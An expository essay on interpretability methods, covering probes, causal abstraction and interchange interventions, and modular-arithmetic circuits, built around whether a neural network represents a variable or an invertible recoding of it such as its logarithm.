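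Selectivity and code length can't decide between a variable and its recoding unless the investigator has already restricted which probes may be used. In a classification task, renaming the labels changes neither measure. When the probe predicts a quantity, needing an exponential can increase the code length, but the increase depends on which probes were chosen beforehand. If those probes have an exponential built in, using it adds nothing to the code length.

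### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject limiting the complexity of probes. They argue that a better probe makes D smaller and brings H(X) − L closer to the true mutual information, so researchers should use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the state encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because mutual information does not distinguish between the two. They also ask why selectivity should penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

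Pimentel and colleagues propose a different control, which compares the state with a version of it that has lost some information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It yielded more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by about 12% at most. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the states are equivalent as long as the control is random.

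They concede that BERT may make grammar easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, noting that the theory of Xu and colleagues may already provide one. Much of the dispute therefore comes from measuring different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a state carries any information about a number's size should use the best probe available. But a good enough probe will always recover a number and its logarithm equally well, so a researcher who wants to compare the two has to restrict the probe and justify the restriction, and the result is then a claim about the information's format.

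### How language models hold the size of numbers

Published studies have described the code for number size as linear, roughly logarithmic, or digit by digit, but these descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to three language models: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They trained a linear regression probe on each layer. Despite the title, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the numbers vary too widely for a stable fit. R² was high at every layer, and a probe with a hidden layer had no clear advantage. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

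The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. If all lengths are equally common and numbers are spread evenly within each length, a reader that uses only the number of digits will explain about 99% of the variance of log₂ x. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions from the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B fell into bands by length. By layer 10 the predictions followed individual numbers closely, which is good evidence of a finer code there.

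*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) instead projects the states onto a single line, using principal component analysis (which finds the direction in which the states vary most) and a related method, and examines how the numbers are spaced along it. The spacing is compressed, much like the logarithmic "mental number line" that psychologists have proposed for humans.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, averaged the network's states for each number, and calculated the distance between every pair of averages. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in the logarithm explained 83–88% of the variance in these distances, while differences in the number itself explained 14–32%. The logarithm also did better in every layer he tested in the second half of the network, and he found the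 same in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Cacioli's linear probe was no help in this comparison. Each state had 4,096 values and there were only 26 magnitudes to fit, so the probe predicted the logarithm perfectly at every layer. It could have fitted x just as well, or 26 random numbers. Requiring a reader to be linear is a real restriction only if the investigator tests it on magnitudes left out of training.

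The "linear" and "logarithmic" findings are compatible. "Linear" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the reader, while "logarithmic" in the other two studies describes the spacing. A state that moves an equal step each time the number doubles would produce both results. Zhu and colleagues report fitting only the logarithm, although Cacioli says they found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, and explains this by pointing out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

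The digit-by-digit code is a more serious alternative. Cacioli reports that Levy and Geva found that language models encode each digit separately as a point on a circle. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around it, 9 is next to 0, and a linear regression on the two coordinates explains only about 63% of the variance in the digit's value. A linear classifier can still identify every digit. Two researchers using "linear probes" on the same circle could therefore disagree about how well the state encodes the digit.

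Cacioli answers that the logarithm accounts for 55–63% of the variance in his distances and the number of digits for only 8–15%. But the number of digits doesn't determine which digits they are. He planned to test for periodic patterns only if the simpler models fitted badly, which never happened. His results therefore don't rule out a digit code alongside the compressed one. Zhu and colleagues found some support for such a code in Mistral-7B. When they replaced the state at one digit of a number, the model's answer changed as if only that digit had changed.

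A state with thousands of numbers has room to encode both x and log x. Distances between states mostly reflect the directions in which the states vary most, but a linear reader can also use a direction in which they vary very little. If the state contains the values of the hundreds, tens and units digits in linear form, a linear reader can even compute x by adding 100 times the hundreds digit, 10 times the tens digit and the units digit. It could then extract both x and log x from the same state, so usable information would not favour either. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes an influential model from psychology in which people likewise hold numbers in several formats (digits, words and approximate magnitudes) and switch between them as a task requires.

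To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the readers, a researcher could fit x, log x and the individual digits from the same states of the same model, and test all the fits on the same unseen numbers. Over such a wide range, R² for x depends almost entirely on the largest numbers, so it would help to report the errors for each length of number as well as R².

### Which reader counts

The verdict can change with the reader, so one could object that it describes the researcher's tools and not the network. Baker and colleagues accept that a format's usability always depends on assumptions about the reader. A simple reader can't extract an object's identity from the retina's output, but the rest of the person's visual system can. They therefore suggest that the retina might represent object identity for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. Similarly,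 an encrypted file might represent its original contents only for people who have the key and the means to decrypt it.

An encrypted file is a recoding of the original, since encryption with a fixed key is invertible. If we allow any reader at all, we have no basis for saying that the file is in the encrypted format rather than the original one.

The best reply is that a network has its own reader, its later layers. Harding treats a probe as a stand-in for the ways those layers could decode the state, and thinks researchers should choose probes that are plausible stand-ins. She suggests that probes be linear and small, but regards both constraints as open to revision. On this view, control tasks rest on the assumption that the network's later layers don't extract the variable by memorising it.

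It is less clear that linear probes are the right stand-ins. Baker and colleagues note that linear decoding could be too strict a standard for brains, because single neurons can perform non-linear operations. It could also be too lenient, because each neuron connects to only a few others and so can't use every weighted sum of the activity.

The reply also leaves open how many of the later layers to count. In the worked example, the state was s = log₂ x. Let r(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation that many neural networks use in their hidden layers. Then, for all five values,

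x = 1 + s + r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) + 4r(s − 3)

One small hidden layer is therefore enough to recover x exactly. log₂ x is easier to recover than x if the reader is only the weighted sum at the start of the next layer, but the two are again equally recoverable if the reader is everything from there to the output. I think the reply makes the choice of reader a question about the network, but the answer may be only that log₂ x is available one step earlier than x. That is much weaker than the claim that the network represents log₂ x and not x.

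We also can't look up how the later layers decode a state. Researchers know every weight in those layers, but Harding points out that the weights reveal little about how the layers handle a property such as a word's part of speech. She doesn't expect any single probe to match what the layers do, so she recommends training several plausible probes and checking that a conclusion holds for all of them. The result is fairly secure if every plausible probe decodes log x better than x. If adding one hidden layer to the probe removes the difference, the result depends on an assumption about the probe that the investigator should state.

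Restricted probes are useful even if they don't resemble the network's later layers. Flexible probes often succeed at many layers, while restricted ones tend to succeed only in a narrower range. Harding suggests using a simple linear probe to decide where to intervene, because it can identify the layers where a variable is easiest to extract, even if later layers use that variable non-linearly.

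## Testing for use by intervening on the state

A probe can extract a variable that the network's later layers ignore, so the next check is to intervene on the state at the place where the probe succeeded. It is difficult to use this check to distinguish a variable from its recoding, because changing a positive number, for example, also changes its logarithm.

### Harding's test for use

According to Harding, a network uses a state's information about a variable Z if reducing that information, while leaving the state otherwise unchanged, would make the output worse. Testing this counterfactual experimentally takes four steps.

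The investigator starts with a set of probes that could plausibly decode Z the way the later layers do. The set includes only probes that decode Z successfully, because the test concerns what happens if the later layers can decode Z correctly.

The change to the state must then meet what Harding calls the ablate condition. If a(h) is the state after the change, every successful stand-in g must be less certain about Z than before:

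H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here g(h) is the set of probabilities that the probe assigns to the values of Z, and H is their entropy. The condition does not depend on whether the probe's original answer was right. It applies to all the stand-ins because a change that confuses one probe might leave the later layers with another way to decode Z.

The change must also meet the control condition, which covers everything else the state carries. For every property Y other than Z, the successful stand-ins for Y must give nearly the same predictions as before:

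KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Harding uses BERT to show why an intervention's side effects matter. BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose an investigator removes the state's information about which nouns are singular, and BERT stops preferring "waves" to "wave". BERT may have been using the number of the nouns, but if the change also scrambled the information about sentence structure, it may instead have lost track of which noun is the subject.

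Finally, the output has to degrade "in an expected way". In an example from one of the paper's referees, a model continuing "the man with the children" initially gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change moves both to 50%, the model has probably been using information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still gives the singular a much higher probability. Harding treats such a result as a sign that the change interfered with some other property and so failed the control condition. The investigator also has to work out in advance which inputs Z matters for, because damage on other inputs is a sign of the same problem.

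Existing methods only approximate these conditions. For example, iterative null space projection trains a linear probe for Z, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats both steps with a new probe until the process converges. Non-linear probes can still recover Z afterwards, so the method fails the ablate condition if the later layers might decode Z non-linearly. It can also fail the control condition, because the directions it removes may overlap with those that carry other properties.

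### Applying the test to a recoding

Suppose a probe for grammatical number assigns 99% to "singular" and 1% to "plural", and a change to the state moves both to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, so the change meets the ablate condition for this probe. If we recode grammatical number as a digit, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural, we can get a probe for the digit by renaming the first probe's outputs. Its predictions also move from 99% and 1% to 50% each. The divergence between its old and new predictions is 0.92 bits, so the change fails the control condition, which requires a divergence of roughly zero.

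The same thing happens with any exact recoding f(Z). Any change that makes the stand-ins for Z less certain changes the predictions for f(Z) to the same extent. If f(Z) counts as one of the properties other than Z, no substantial change to a state can meet both conditions, so nobody can run the test on any variable.

Singular/plural and 0/1 are plausibly a single property under two names, as are temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the same reasoning would make a number and its logarithm a single property, which would settle by definition whether a network represents a variable or a recoding of it.

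In practice, investigators leave recodings off the list of properties to control for. Harding accepts that nobody can control for every property, and expects researchers to choose those that feature in plausible explanations of the network's behaviour. The test works again once f(Z) is off the list, but it then gives the same result for Z and f(Z).

Harding writes that when two properties are correlated in the training data, there may be cases where the failure to change either one without the other shows that it is "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the states represent. But the method may be at fault instead, and she suggests that running the experiment on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold might help. No such inputs exist for a variable and an exact recoding of it. The failure is then guaranteed whatever the network is like, so it is hardly a discovery about the network, although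 it might still reflect a real indeterminacy.

Conditional recodings cause a related problem. In Othello, any two of a disc's colour, its owner and whose turn it is determine the third, so no intervention can change only one of them. The investigator has to choose which of the other two to hold fixed and should report that choice.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

An ablation tests only whether the output gets worse in roughly the right way. A researcher who has a complete hypothesis about how the network computes its answer can predict exactly what the network should output after an intervention.

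Causal abstraction is the theory behind such predictions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, usually from the others. Running the model means computing the variables in order. Intervening means overriding a rule, most simply by fixing a variable's value, and running the model again. A network is a large causal model whose variables are its activations, and a proposed algorithm is a much smaller one.

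An alignment map τ translates states of the network N into values of the variables in the algorithm A. A second function, ω, matches interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

So intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the matching intervention and then running the algorithm.

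The alignment maps that researchers use generally have two parts. The first is a change of coordinates that loses no information about the state, such as a rotation. The second gives each variable its own group of coordinates and a read-off function that converts them into a value. In one of the paper's examples, a small network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes r(x₁ − x₂) and r(x₂ − x₁), where r turns negative numbers into zero. These two activations are equal exactly when the inputs match, so the read-off function for the variable "same" checks whether they are equal, and no change of coordinates is necessary.

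The most common experiment is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network is hypothesized to add three numbers a, b and c by computing S = a + b and then S + c. The investigator runs the network on a source input, say 4, 5, 6, and records the values of the coordinates aligned with S, which should represent 9. The investigator then runs the network on a base input, say 1, 2, 3, and replaces the values of those coordinates with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

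Researchers usually have to search for the right coordinates. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state while the network's weights stay frozen. Each trial rotates both states, swaps a few coordinates between them and rotates the result back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a broader version that allows any invertible linear map.

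Under a rival hypothesis, the network computes L = log₁₀(a + b) and then outputs 10ᴸ + c. The source input gives L = log₁₀ 9, so after the interchange the rival algorithm also outputs 10^(log₁₀ 9) + 3 = 12. In general, if the original algorithm outputs g(S, c), the rival outputs g(f⁻¹(L), c), where L = f(S). Setting S to s therefore has the same effect as setting L to f(s). The experimenter does both with the same intervention, copying some coordinates from one run to another without having to specify a value for S or L. The two hypotheses therefore make the same prediction on every trial and have the same accuracy.

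Restricting the search to rotations doesn't help distinguish S from log S, because it constrains the change of coordinates, but S and log S differ in the read-off function, which can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that distributed alignment search mostly ignores how that function works and relies on the network's final output. An investigator could require a linear read-off, but would then be choosing a reader, as with usable information.

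Two results generalize the tie. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves, for a class of causal models with hidden factors, that recoding each factor by any invertible function leaves all observations unchanged, with or without interventions. Extra conditions narrow the possible recodings to those that preserve order, or to changes of scale and origin. A proof in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) indicates that if two algorithms are each an abstraction of the other, any network that implements one also implements the other. This applies to the algorithms with S and log S.

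### The XNOR circuit and its recarving

Recoding a single variable is the simplest case. More generally, one can replace the whole set of variables with another set that carries the same information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a recarving.

Their example is a circuit with four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. XNOR gives 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The circuit computes B₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂ and B₂ = A₃ XNOR A₄, and outputs B₁ XNOR B₂. In other words, the circuit checks whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and whether those two answers agree. In the recarved circuit, D₁ is the same as B₁, but D₂ is computed directly from all four inputs and equals the final answer, so the output copies D₂. We can recover the original variables from the new ones, since B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = D₁ XNOR D₂.

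The circuits always agree if nobody intervenes. The table gives their values on the input 1, 0, 1, 1.

| | Original circuit | Recarved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, output 0 | D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0, output 0 |
| Fix B₁ or D₁ at 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, output 1 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, output 0 |
| Fix D₁ at 1 and compute D₂ as A₃ XNOR A₄ | | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 1, output 1 |

Fixing B₁ changes the original circuit's output, but fixing D₁ doesn't change the recarved circuit's output, because D₂ doesn't depend on D₁. To reproduce the intervention on B₁ in the recarved circuit, we also have to replace the rule that computes D₂.

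The paper reports a general theorem that any one-to-one translation of the values of a causal model's variables into values of new variables yields a model that is an exact transformation of the original, relative to a matching set of interventions. Each simple intervention on the new model corresponds to an operation on the original, though that operation may be complicated and rewrite several rules. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the same construction to study whether an abstraction still holds after a change of coordinates.

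The phrase "relative to a matching set of interventions" matters because the result depends on which interventions we allow. No intervention can distinguish the circuits if we allow rule replacements, but the second row of the table does distinguish them if we allow only fixing one variable at a time. With a number and its logarithm, fixing one variable always corresponds to fixing the other, so no rule replacement is necessary. Restricting the allowed interventions can therefore break a tie between two ways of dividing up several variables, but not between one variable and its exact recoding.

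Restricting the change of coordinates can have the same effect. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, b₁ and b₂, each +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and the output depends on the sign of their product. The original circuit fits this state, with one coordinate for each variable. The recarved circuit doesn't fit under any rotation, because it needs a direction for D₁ that the investigator can swap without affecting the output, and swapping along any direction in this state affects the output for some pair of inputs. A state with extra coordinates might fit both circuits.

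The same algebra relates owner, turn and colour in Othello. If the later layers work out the legal moves from each disc's owner, replacing only the part of the state that carries the turn should not change the predicted moves. If they combine the disc's colour with the turn, the same replacement should produce the opponent's moves. The disc-flipping experiments by Li's and Nanda's teams held the turn fixed, so they couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. A test that does would need to replace the turn in every later layer, because the network may be able to work it out again from the number of moves.

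### Any algorithm from any network

Trained networks often require some change of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the hierarchical equality task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (same or different). This task has the same structure as the XNOR circuit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that they found no groups of neurons that matched the circuit's variables, but that a rotation of the state revealed them. Accepting rotations raises the question of why more complicated changes of coordinates shouldn't also be acceptable.

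Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow every invertible change of coordinates, the test becomes trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Its layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
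- The network gives the right output on every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, randomly initialised transformers (the type of network behind current language models) almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory for models with a large vocabulary, but in practice these models seem able to produce every output.

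The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer. Each state identifies its input, so for any variable in the algorithm, some function of the state gives the value the variable would have on that input. The map puts these values in separate coordinates and records earlier values in the spare ones. After an intervention on those coordinates, it converts the result into a state from which the network produces whatever the algorithm would output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore works much like a lookup table, and finding it in this way requires perfect knowledge of the network and its states. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

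They then checked whether ordinary training could find such maps. For hierarchical equality, they used a small three-layer network that was over 99% accurate. They compared leaving the coordinates unchanged with applying a linear map of the rotation type and a non-linear map that was itself a reversible neural network. With the non-linear map, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities was nearly perfect at every layer. With the linear map, it fell substantially at the third layer, so where the network appeared to keep those variables depended on the map. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

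Training didn't always find a map. One algorithm copied the first object into a variable and computed the answer from it, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the state contained the first object but the reversible network was too small to use it.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models on the indirect object task. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million, learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. It did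 less well on fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their states had become so similar in direction that the map could not easily extract the information.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight non-linear layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance. So training changed how simple a map could be and still succeed, which could not have been seen from the accuracy of a powerful map alone.

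### Choosing which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow any map, we learn nothing about the network from a successful test. If we allow only linear maps, we assume in advance how the network encodes its variables and may miss any it encodes differently. They compare the dilemma to the debate over how flexible a probe should be.

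The accuracy of linear maps closely followed the model's performance, which is a reason to use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found cases where a linear map had higher interchange accuracy than the model had on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

A linear test can at least give a result that counts against the hypothesis. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in addition, using a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how much of the state to swap. The search was trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. When tested on 64 new pairs, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer in only one pair (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) for another.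 These low rates don't rule out a carry variable, since the search may have missed it.

It is less clear how much a test misses when it is restricted to linear maps. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear "onion" code, in which a symbol's position corresponds to the size of a vector. Geiger, Harding and Icard say there is no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter and colleagues count the days of the week, which some language models arrange on a circle, as evidence against linear coding. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as linear. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate that plane even though no single direction in it gives the day.

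Other researchers have used non-linear maps. One team submitted two to a 2025 competition on locating variables in language models, one of them a simplified, less expressive version. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) cautions that non-linear maps are highly expressive. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains an invertible non-linear map by swapping a feature's coordinates between prompts that have the feature and prompts that don't. An investigator who uses a non-linear map should also train one on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, success on the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

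Even with a linear map, an intervention can produce a state that the network would never reach on real input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues showing that this is common in several methods, including distributed alignment search, and that it is sometimes harmless. It also cites Makelov and colleagues' finding that swapping part of a state can produce the right output through a normally dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues dispute how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scores detectors against them. Such checks could expose some contrived maps, but they can't favour S over log S, because both hypotheses involve the same altered state.

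### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter's theorem. They compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a naive account of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Philosophers hoped to block such arguments by adding causal requirements, but the maps in Sutter's theorem meet those requirements. Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, because even a contrived map guarantees control over the network in principle. But they deny that every true claim of this sort is a good explanation.

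They think that the admissible maps depend on what we want an explanation for. If we wanted to explain only one system's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, they think we would need little more than the causal match. But we usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't observed, or after further training. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the XNOR algorithm and can tell up from down, we would expect the child to manage the task when arrows replace the faces. A map that depends on features unrelated to how the system works gives us no reason to expect this. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task.

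Sutter and colleagues have evidence that this requirement excludes some flexible maps. When they trained a map for the indirect object task on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. However, they don't know why their non-linear maps generalised to unseen examples in the main experiments. Whether a map generalises therefore depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs, so success on held-out data is hard to interpret without a description of that data.

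Testing whether an alignment map generalises to new inputs is a sensible way to rule out contrived maps, and it gives some support to the linear restriction where linear maps predict well. But it can't distinguish a variable from an exact recoding of it. An alignment map for S generalises to a new input exactly when the corresponding map for log S does, because the map for log S is the map for S followed by a logarithm.

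One might expect a network whose state is laid out logarithmically to learn multiplication more easily than addition in further training, since adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product. This prediction comes from the layout of the state and the operations available to the later layers. The interchange experiments do not support it, because they would have come out the same under either description.

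## Examining the operations applied to the state

A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, which works because its marks are spaced logarithmically. It has two identical scales, one of which slides along the other. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the upper scale until its 1 is above the 2 on the lower scale, then finds the 3 on the upper scale and reads the 6 below it. On a rule that measures 100 mm from 1 to 10, the 2 is at 30.1 mm and the 3 is at 47.7 mm. These lengths add up to 77.8 mm, which is where the 6 is.

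Interventions can't separate a number from its logarithm, because changing one always changes the other. The operations that later layers apply to the state may help, because they may be simple if the state holds one and complicated if it holds the other. If the state holds logarithms, multiplying two numbers takes a single addition, while adding them takes two exponentials, an addition and another logarithm. An investigator who found that a network adds two states and outputs the product of the two numbers might conclude that the states represent logarithms.

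### Recoding the variable and the operation together

The trouble with this conclusion is that adding logarithms and multiplying numbers are two descriptions of the same process. A slide rule puts two lengths end to end. We can call this addition if we take each length to stand for a logarithm, or multiplication if we take it to stand for a number, and either description always gives the right answer.

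We can redescribe any operation in this way. Suppose an operation g combines x and y into g(x, y), and f is an invertible recoding. The matching operation on the recoded values u = f(x) and v = f(y) is

g*(u, v) = f(g(f⁻¹(u), f⁻¹(v)))

The operation g* undoes the recoding f, applies the original operation g and recodes the result. If f is the base-ten logarithm and g is multiplication, g*(u, v) is u + v. If g is addition, g*(u, v) is log₁₀(10ᵘ + 10ᵛ), which is awkward only if we have already decided which operations count as simple.

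To learn anything about the variable, the investigator therefore has to hold the operation fixed, which rules out some recodings. The table shows which continuous, invertible recodings of a positive number keep an operation correct, meaning that the same operation on the recoded inputs gives the recoded answer.

| Operation held fixed | Recodings of x that still work |
|---|---|
| Comparing sizes | Any increasing function |
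| Addition | Multiples of x, such as 2x |
| Multiplication | Powers of x, such as x² |
| Addition and multiplication | Only x itself |

Doubling every number keeps addition correct, since 2x + 2y = 2(x + y), but not multiplication, since 2x times 2y is 4xy instead of 2xy. Taking logarithms keeps neither correct. If a system both adds and multiplies the same variable, it can't be representing a recoding of that variable, provided the investigator has independent grounds for calling the operations addition and multiplication.

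A network's weights don't show whether it represents a variable or a recoding of it. They may show that a layer adds two activations, but what this does to the represented quantities depends on what the activations stand for. On a slide rule, for example, joining two lengths multiplies two numbers if the lengths stand for their logarithms.

### Modular addition in small networks

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a network's operations in the case of modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs,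 and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

They worked out that it adds angles:

1. The network places each number a on several circles, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The state holds the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It combines the coordinates of a and b using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives the angle for a + b.
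3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the circles. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Scores of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five values of k that the network relied on (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) reduced its performance to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved it.

Using several circles makes the right answer stand out. On a single clock face with 113 positions, where k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. Adding the scores from the network's five circles with equal weights gives the same wrong answer about −2 and the right answer 5.

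On the circle with k = 14, each number a sits where 14a would sit on an ordinary clock face. So does this part of the state represent a or 14a?

### Telling x from 5x

Arithmetic modulo 12 shows why the addition can't determine whether the network represents a variable or a recoding of it. Modulo 12, 5 + 9 = 2. Multiplying each number by 5 and keeping the remainder after division by 12 turns 5 into 1 (from 25), leaves 9 as 9 (from 45), and turns 2 into 10. The sum becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which is also correct.

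This works for every sum, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). Multiplying by 5 is also an exact recoding, because doing it twice restores the original number (25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12). Multiplying by 2 would not be a recoding, because 1 and 7 would both become 2. There are four invertible multipliers modulo 12 (1, 5, 7 and 11) and 112 modulo 113, which is prime. Addition does distinguish zero, which every multiplier leaves unchanged.

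A second operation, held fixed for both x and 5x, would help distinguish them. Modulo 12, 2 × 2 = 4. The recoding turns 2 into 10 and 4 into 8, but 10 × 10 is 4, not 8, so a system that also multiplied would fit x and not 5x. A network trained only to add doesn't provide this evidence.

The link to the input and output tokens does give a reason to prefer one description over the other. Suppose a network adds modulo 12 on a circle where the token "5" sits at one o'clock, "9" at nine o'clock and "2" at ten o'clock. If the tokens have their usual meanings, describing the state as x lets each number keep its meaning from input to output. Describing it as 5x requires multiplying by 5 on the way in and again on the way out. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on a similar link. To simplify their discussion, they assume that inputs and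 outputs already have content, and they use that content together with causal role to assign content to the states in between.

For these small networks, that assumption depends on the researcher's labels. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and multiplying all the labels by 5 leaves the complete table of sums modulo 12 unchanged, so nothing in the task distinguishes the symbol for "1" from the symbol for "5". The same is not true for a language model, whose training text also contains the token "5" in counts, dates and prices.

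The operations can still reveal differences that the state alone does not. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only one added angles as just described, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. The other had a restricted attention mechanism and used what the paper calls the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works from their midpoint inside the circle.

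On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the centre, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, so that line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite points such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre.

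This weakness made it possible to identify the Pizza network, whose confidence in the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were. That distance shouldn't matter if the network were adding angles. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

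The three circles had steps of 17, 3 and 44, so it is as accurate to say that the state held 17x, 3x and 44x as to say that it held x. Both algorithms work with any of these multipliers, so finding out which algorithm a network uses doesn't help to decide whether it represents x or 17x.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the multiplier as a change of variables. Relabeling the inputs to each neuron so that its activity goes through exactly one cycle makes neurons from Clock and Pizza networks look much alike. The paper describes Clock and Pizza as versions of one algorithm, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates and several circles together leave only one. Whether the two networks perform the same operation therefore also depends on how much detail the description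 includes.

### A slide rule for modular multiplication

A network trained to multiply can do so by adding logarithms, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. Each of these numbers therefore has a logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to produce it. To multiply 4 by 6, the network can add their logarithms, 4 and 3, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3¹, or 3. This matches ordinary multiplication, where 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

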